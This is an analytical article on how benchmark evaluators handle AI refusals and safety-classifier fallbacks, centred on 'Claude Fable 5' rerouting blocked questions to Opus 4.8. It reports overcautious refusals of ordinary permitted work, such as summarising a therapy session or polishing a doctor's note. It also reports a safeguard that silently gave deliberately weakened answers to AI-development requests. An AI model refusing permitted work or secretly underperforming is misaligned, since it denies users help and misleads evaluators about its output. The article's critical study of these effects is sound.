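Excluding the four refusing models also changes which domain appears easiest. Across all 20 models, games had the highest share of correct answers, at 27.8%, followed by business systems at 25.5%. Among the other 16, business systems were slightly ahead, by 25.6% to 25.3%. The Claude models had refused relatively few of the games and done well on them, which raised the overall average for games.

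### Two tests with few refusals

The scoring rule matters much less on most tests, because they have far fewer refusals than GlobeBench. In *HealMed*, even GPT-4o refused only 0.44% of the questions overall, so counting refusals as failures instead of excluding them would lower its pass rate by less than half a percentage point.

In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health and had three judge models grade the replies against doctors' criteria. Claude Opus 5 refused ten conversations, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. The ten that Opus 5 refused include a request to summarise a therapy session for a patient and one to polish the grammar of a doctor's note. In another, someone asks whether it is safe to stop taking an anxiety medicine abruptly. An empty reply to that question does not protect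 the person asking, so such a refusal counts against a model on safety as well as usefulness.

The researchers sent the empty replies to the judges like any others. Because the criteria can subtract points, some refusals scored below zero, one at −0.34. A refusal in this test can therefore lower a model's score more than an ordinary failure scored as zero would.

Even so, the effect on the totals was small. Opus 5 scored 0.620 with its refusals graded and 0.631 with them excluded. Full marks on all ten refusals would have given it about 0.637. Excluding them would nominally move Opus 5 ahead of the leader, Kimi K2.6, which scored 0.627. A refusal rate of 1.6% could change the order at the top only because the leading scores were so close. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 0.598 to 0.641, and Flathers and colleagues treat the top five models as tied under either rule.

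In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models to label jokes as harmful or safe, using 3,000 texts, 6,005 images and 1,202 videos in English, Arabic or no particular language. When a provider blocked a joke and returned nothing, the researchers recorded the label "harmful". A blocked joke therefore counts as a correct answer whenever the joke really is harmful, unlike under failure scoring or exclusion. This is somewhat reasonable, since a content filter has in effect classified the joke as harmful.

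If a blocked response counts as a "harmful" label, a system could score well without labelling anything. People had judged 1,037 of the 1,202 videos harmful, so a service that blocked every video would have had an accuracy of 86%, compared with 69% for the best model in the test. In practice, blocked or empty responses made up only between 0.03% and 0.50% of the items for each closed model.

With so few blocks, the rule can't explain much about the ranking either. Sharshar and colleagues suggest at one point that stricter safeguards helped make Gemini 3 Pro score lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the provider blocked only 18 of the 6,005 images for Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 18 were Arabic images and all counted as mistakes, they would account for only 0.8 points of the 13.8-point accuracy gap on the 2,304 Arabic images. The paper's appendix concludes, more convincingly, that the blocks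 made no material difference. Its other explanation, that Gemini 3 Pro more often read harmful jokes as harmless fun, fits the figures better.

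## How evaluators have reported models that refuse

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safety classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and many about cybersecurity. Evaluators could accept the refusals or turn on a fallback that sent blocked questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its release. By then, evaluators had used several rules for handling refusals and published all the resulting scores under the name "Claude Fable 5".

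### The June 2026 scores

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before the launch and published a blended score, which included answers from Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and five ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Counting refusals as failures can lower a model's score by up to one point for each percent of tasks it refuses, so that rule might have put Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5.

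On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the index's ten tests, Fable 5 scored 53% with a fallback rate of 9%, and Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on its own. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about four points. By this rough estimate, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% if refusals counted as failures, which is still the highest score.

A fallback can also give one company's models an advantage. Under Artificial Analysis's current rules, a closed model may score lower if every available API blocks a question, but a blocked request to Fable 5 can still earn points through the fallback to Opus. Artificial Analysis calls the effect of blocked questions immaterial, which is probably true for models that rarely refuse.

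Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU as the tests this mainly affected. The company also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an overview in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, compares the two sets of scores. The overall Vals Index hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so most of its tasks evidently didn't trigger the classifiers. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

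Those two GPQA scores show roughly how often Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 added 37.6 points by answering questions that Fable 5 refused, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Together, the two models got 6.8% wrong. If Opus 4.8 made all of those mistakes, Fable 5 refused 44.4% of the questions, which is the highest possible rate. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered is 55.56% divided by the share it answered.

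| What the GPQA Diamond score measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, the same weights with fewer safeguards, as tested by Anthropic | 94.1% |
| Fable 5 with fallback answers | 93.18% |
| Fable 5 on the questions it answered | 89% to 100% |
| Fable 5 with refusals as failures | 55.56% |

The 55.56% is therefore a good indication of what a developer would have received in June by sending these questions to the API with the default settings, but it is a very poor measure of how much science the model knows.

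The team behind Agents' Last Exam had to separate the two models' work after the fact. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the test, describes it as a project co-led by UC Berkeley RDI, with tasks from 55 industries. The team ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event. According to *The Batch*, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and these were the pass rates:

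| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched (Fable 5 did all the work) | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| Composite (all tasks) | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

These figures aren't quite consistent. If Opus 4.8 had handled 35% of the tasks, the composite would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% implies that it handled only about 15%. The 35% may count tasks differently from the pass rates. The untouched score also doesn't support the newsletter's general statement that Fable 5 ranked highest on questions it answered itself, since GPT-5.5 scored a point higher.

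ARC Prize published no verified result for Fable 5 in June because of Anthropic's data retention terms. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores might come from a test with any later version of the safeguards, but they appear beside the model's release date, June 9, 2026, so a reader could easily assume that ARC Prize tested it that day.

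Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the research group Epoch AI ran out of time to finish testing Fable 5. On the part of its mathematics test, FrontierMath, that Epoch AI had finished, Fable 5 scored 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the highest. Epoch AI still put Fable 5 first on its overall capabilities index, which relied heavily on those results. Mathematics wasn't among the subjects the classifiers targeted, although one user reported a block on a pure mathematics question. The unfinished tests might have included more refusals.

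### A test that Fable 5 refused completely

ProgramBench gives a model a compiled program and its documentation and asks for source code that behaves the same way. Security researchers do similar work when they analyze unknown software. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 refused all 200 tasks and scored 0%, but still ranked first on the leaderboard. The score and the ranking can't both come from the same scoring rule. Most likely, Opus 4.8 wrote the programs and the leaderboard credited them to Fable 5, since a chart in *The Batch* gives ProgramBench a fallback rate of 100%.

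Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety and capability report, gives no ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block the task itself. It reports scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs failed too many of their own tests.

Endor Labs, a software security company, asked Fable 5 to replace vulnerable code with safe code in a different set of 200 security tasks, and saw no content-policy blocks. But the model timed out more often than any other the company had tested, which lowered its score. The difference in refusals between this test and ProgramBench suggests that "cybersecurity" is too broad a label to predict what Fable 5 will refuse.

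A few refusals can change which of two models with close scores ranks higher. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Fable 5 scores zero on those tasks, its average falls to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 leads unless it averaged less than about 32 points on them.

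### Shares of sessions, tasks and tokens

Anthropic said at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis found it on about 8% of tasks. Both figures can be right, because a session is a stretch of ordinary use that may contain many requests, and a task is one item in a test.

The mix of topics probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the classifiers block 90% of science questions and 1% of everything else. If science makes up 4% of users' requests, the classifiers block 4.6% of all requests. If science makes up 8% of a test, the same classifiers block 8.1% of the test's questions.

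The fallback rate also depends on whether it is measured per session or per request. A session with 20 requests counts once, whether the classifiers decline one request or ten. If 5% of such sessions contain a fallback and the requests are independent, the rate per request is about 0.26%.

In September, Artificial Analysis used a third measure for Claude Fable 5.1, reporting that fallback models had produced about 4% of output tokens. This doesn't show that fallback had halved since June, because a share of tokens can't be compared directly with a share of tasks. For example, an evaluation might contain 92 agent tasks that take 50,000 tokens each and eight science questions that Opus, as the fallback model, answers in 5,000 tokens each. Fallback would then affect 8% of the tasks but produce less than 1% of the tokens.

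### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and chose which to test based on each evaluation's purpose. Only four tests in the system card's summary table have scores for both.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
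| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark with a noticeable gap between the two configurations. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Anthropic doesn't give a score that counts those trials as failures, but it could be at most 79.1%, even if Fable 5 succeeded in every other trial. Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points under Anthropic's scoring, but would trail it by at least 3.6 points if fallbacks counted as failures.

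When Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities, it mostly wants to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Several of its biology tests used a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported ability and refusal separately in a test of online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run a campaign on its own, and the fully trained model refused the tasks.

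METR and UK AISI contributed tests to the June system card. AISI tested the model's cyber ability and, separately, how well its safeguards resisted attack. METR's results were consistent with Anthropic's judgement that the model could not yet replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of its models, some without refusal training. OpenAI did much the same when METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol.

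### How the safeguards changed

The programmer Simon Willison noted that, under one of its original safeguards, Fable 5 gave less effective answers without notifying users when it detected requests to help develop advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and by June 11 it had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on building training systems in the first two days could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best effort.

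Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cyber classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that the new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

A retest shows how much this may have mattered. Mercor, the company behind APEX-SWE, had tested Fable 5 in June and ran it again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these scores:

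| Test | June version | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration (connecting software systems) | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability (debugging from system records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (professional services) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall APEX-SWE score fell by about ten points, to 54.8%, though it was still the highest. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging, where Anthropic had predicted more false alarms, and the professional services score hardly moved. The new classifier is therefore a convincing explanation. Comparing the number of fallbacks in the two runs would show how much of the loss the classifier caused.

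On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products, mainly on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, now Opus 5.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and changed its safeguards again. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A small test by Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains a widely used web framework, provides a little evidence of this. Fable 5 had failed all three attempts at a task worded like a security report, whereas Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in it.

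Specialists saw much less improvement. On the day of the release, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, reported on 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1. The model answered only seven of 100 tasks in one drug-development test and refused every long task. These results are consistent with Anthropic's 85% because that figure describes ordinary use of its products, where most users ask about lab results and symptoms. LatchBio's tests include much of the professional work that Anthropic had deliberately kept blocked.

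Refusal rates also depended heavily on the software around the model. On a test called SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every test outside biosecurity. An evaluator who reports Fable 5.1's refusal rate without naming the program leaves out a choice that can nearly triple the figure.

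LatchBio also found that most refusals outside biosecurity came after the model had started work. By then, it had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. These refusals may have come late because the classifiers check files that the model opens.

Fable 5's score can also change because the evaluator changes the index, which is another reason to report a score with its date. Artificial Analysis gave the model 64.9 in June. In July, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, listed it at 60 on the same index, and by September Artificial Analysis listed it at 62. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rose by two points between July and September, which suggests that the index changed, not the models.

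### Fable 5.1 and the newest models

Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and again published scores with and without their help. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the following figures:

| Test | With fallback | Fallback-assisted tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
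| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), has by far the largest drop when assisted tasks count as failures. Fallback models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. The percentages correspond to 60 successes when fallback was allowed, 28 of them unassisted. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, while 16% of the assisted tasks succeeded. The unassisted tasks may have been easier. Counting every assisted task as a failure is also harsh, because Fable 5.1 may have done useful work on some of them before a classifier stopped it.

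Vals AI says the effect was largest on SRE Bench, at 12 points. This implies a much smaller loss on GPQA than the 38 points in June, as one would expect after the changes to the biology classifier.

By late 2026, evaluators had to consider refusals for Anthropic's cheaper models as well. Anthropic says the models with classifiers that can decline a request now include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The classifiers differ in strictness. For example, biology questions didn't trigger a fallback in Opus 5 when it came out, because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that field than Fable 5.

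Published tables rarely show such differences. ARC Prize lists Opus 5.5 at 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Fable 5.2 (93.8%), Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) and GPT-6.2 (95.8%), with no column for refusals or fallback. This may not matter for abstract puzzles, which contain little that would trigger a safety filter. In other subjects, refusals are a problem for other models as well as Claude. In July, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* examined how models from several developers handle political criticism. Some refusals were very short and gave no reason, while others cited law, policy or safety.

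Settings other than fallback can cause similar disputes. After two API settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI argued that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation". François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told The Decoder that companies may use different general-purpose settings if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. The same condition would suit fallback if evaluators also reported the refusal rate.

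### What each evaluator disclosed

| Evaluator and model | Date | Refusal or fallback rate | Fallback model | Affected items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 | June 9 | About 8% of tasks | Opus 4.8 | Mostly three science and knowledge tests | Blended only |
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 | September 1 | About 4% of output tokens | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | Not given | Blended only |
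| Vals AI, Fable 5 | June 9 | Nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Four tests named | With fallback and with refusals as failures |
| Vals AI, Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 74% on SRE Bench, 9% on Terminal-Bench | Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Task counts for two tests | Both, for four tests and the index |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | June | About 35% of tasks | Opus 4.8 | Science tasks | Untouched, diverted and composite |
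| ARC Prize, Fable 5 | Test date not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | One score per test |
| ProgramBench, Fable 5, as reported by Machine Heart | June | 100% | Probably Opus 4.8 | All 200 tasks | 0%, but first on the leaderboard |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, revised June 11 | 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials | Opus 4.8 | No list of tasks | Both configurations on four tests |
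| Mercor, Fable 5 | After July 1 | Not given | Opus 4.8 | Effect shown by type of task | June and re-release scores |
| LatchBio, Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 16.8% or 49.3% on one test, depending on the program | Not given | Types of task described | Little weight on scores, since so few tasks remained |

### Whose score is it?

Mowshowitz argues that when a classifier passes a question from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the fallback answer should count towards Fable 5's score, because it is part of what Anthropic sells. He accepts that Fable 5's score will then differ from that of Mythos 5. A score calculated this way accurately reflects what people get in Claude's apps, but not what developers get with the API's default settings.

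A blended score also measures a product made of two models, so it can hide how little one of them contributed. If Fable 5 refused every question in a test, its blended score would equal that of Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models available in June. A customer who saw that respectable score might pay for Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 would have given the same answers at half the listed price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Anthropic billed for rerouted requests, and puts the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index at $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8. A blended score can also rise without any change to Fable 5 if Anthropic replaces the fallback model with a better one.

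Testing without the classifiers comes closer to measuring the model's own ability. *The Batch* objects that such a score describes a version the public can't access. It also says that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5, which is a slight overstatement because METR and AISI contributed tests, though outsiders did need Anthropic's cooperation. The score without classifiers is most useful for estimating what someone who stole the weights could do, and least useful to a biologist choosing a subscription.

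Counting refusals as failures gives the biologist a more useful number, as long as the test resembles their work and the classifiers stay the same. But that number doesn't isolate the model's ability, and the GPQA result shows how much the two can differ. A reader who saw only the 55.56% might think Fable 5 was bad at science. Someone going by the 93.18% alone might buy it for a chemistry project and then find that Opus was answering many of their questions.

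Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on every test, with the percentage of items that triggered a safeguard. *The Batch* says evaluators should report the performance developers can rely on as well as the peak score. Vals AI's September figures for SRE Bench come closest to meeting both requests, because readers can use the two scores and the number of assisted tasks to calculate the success rate on unassisted tasks.
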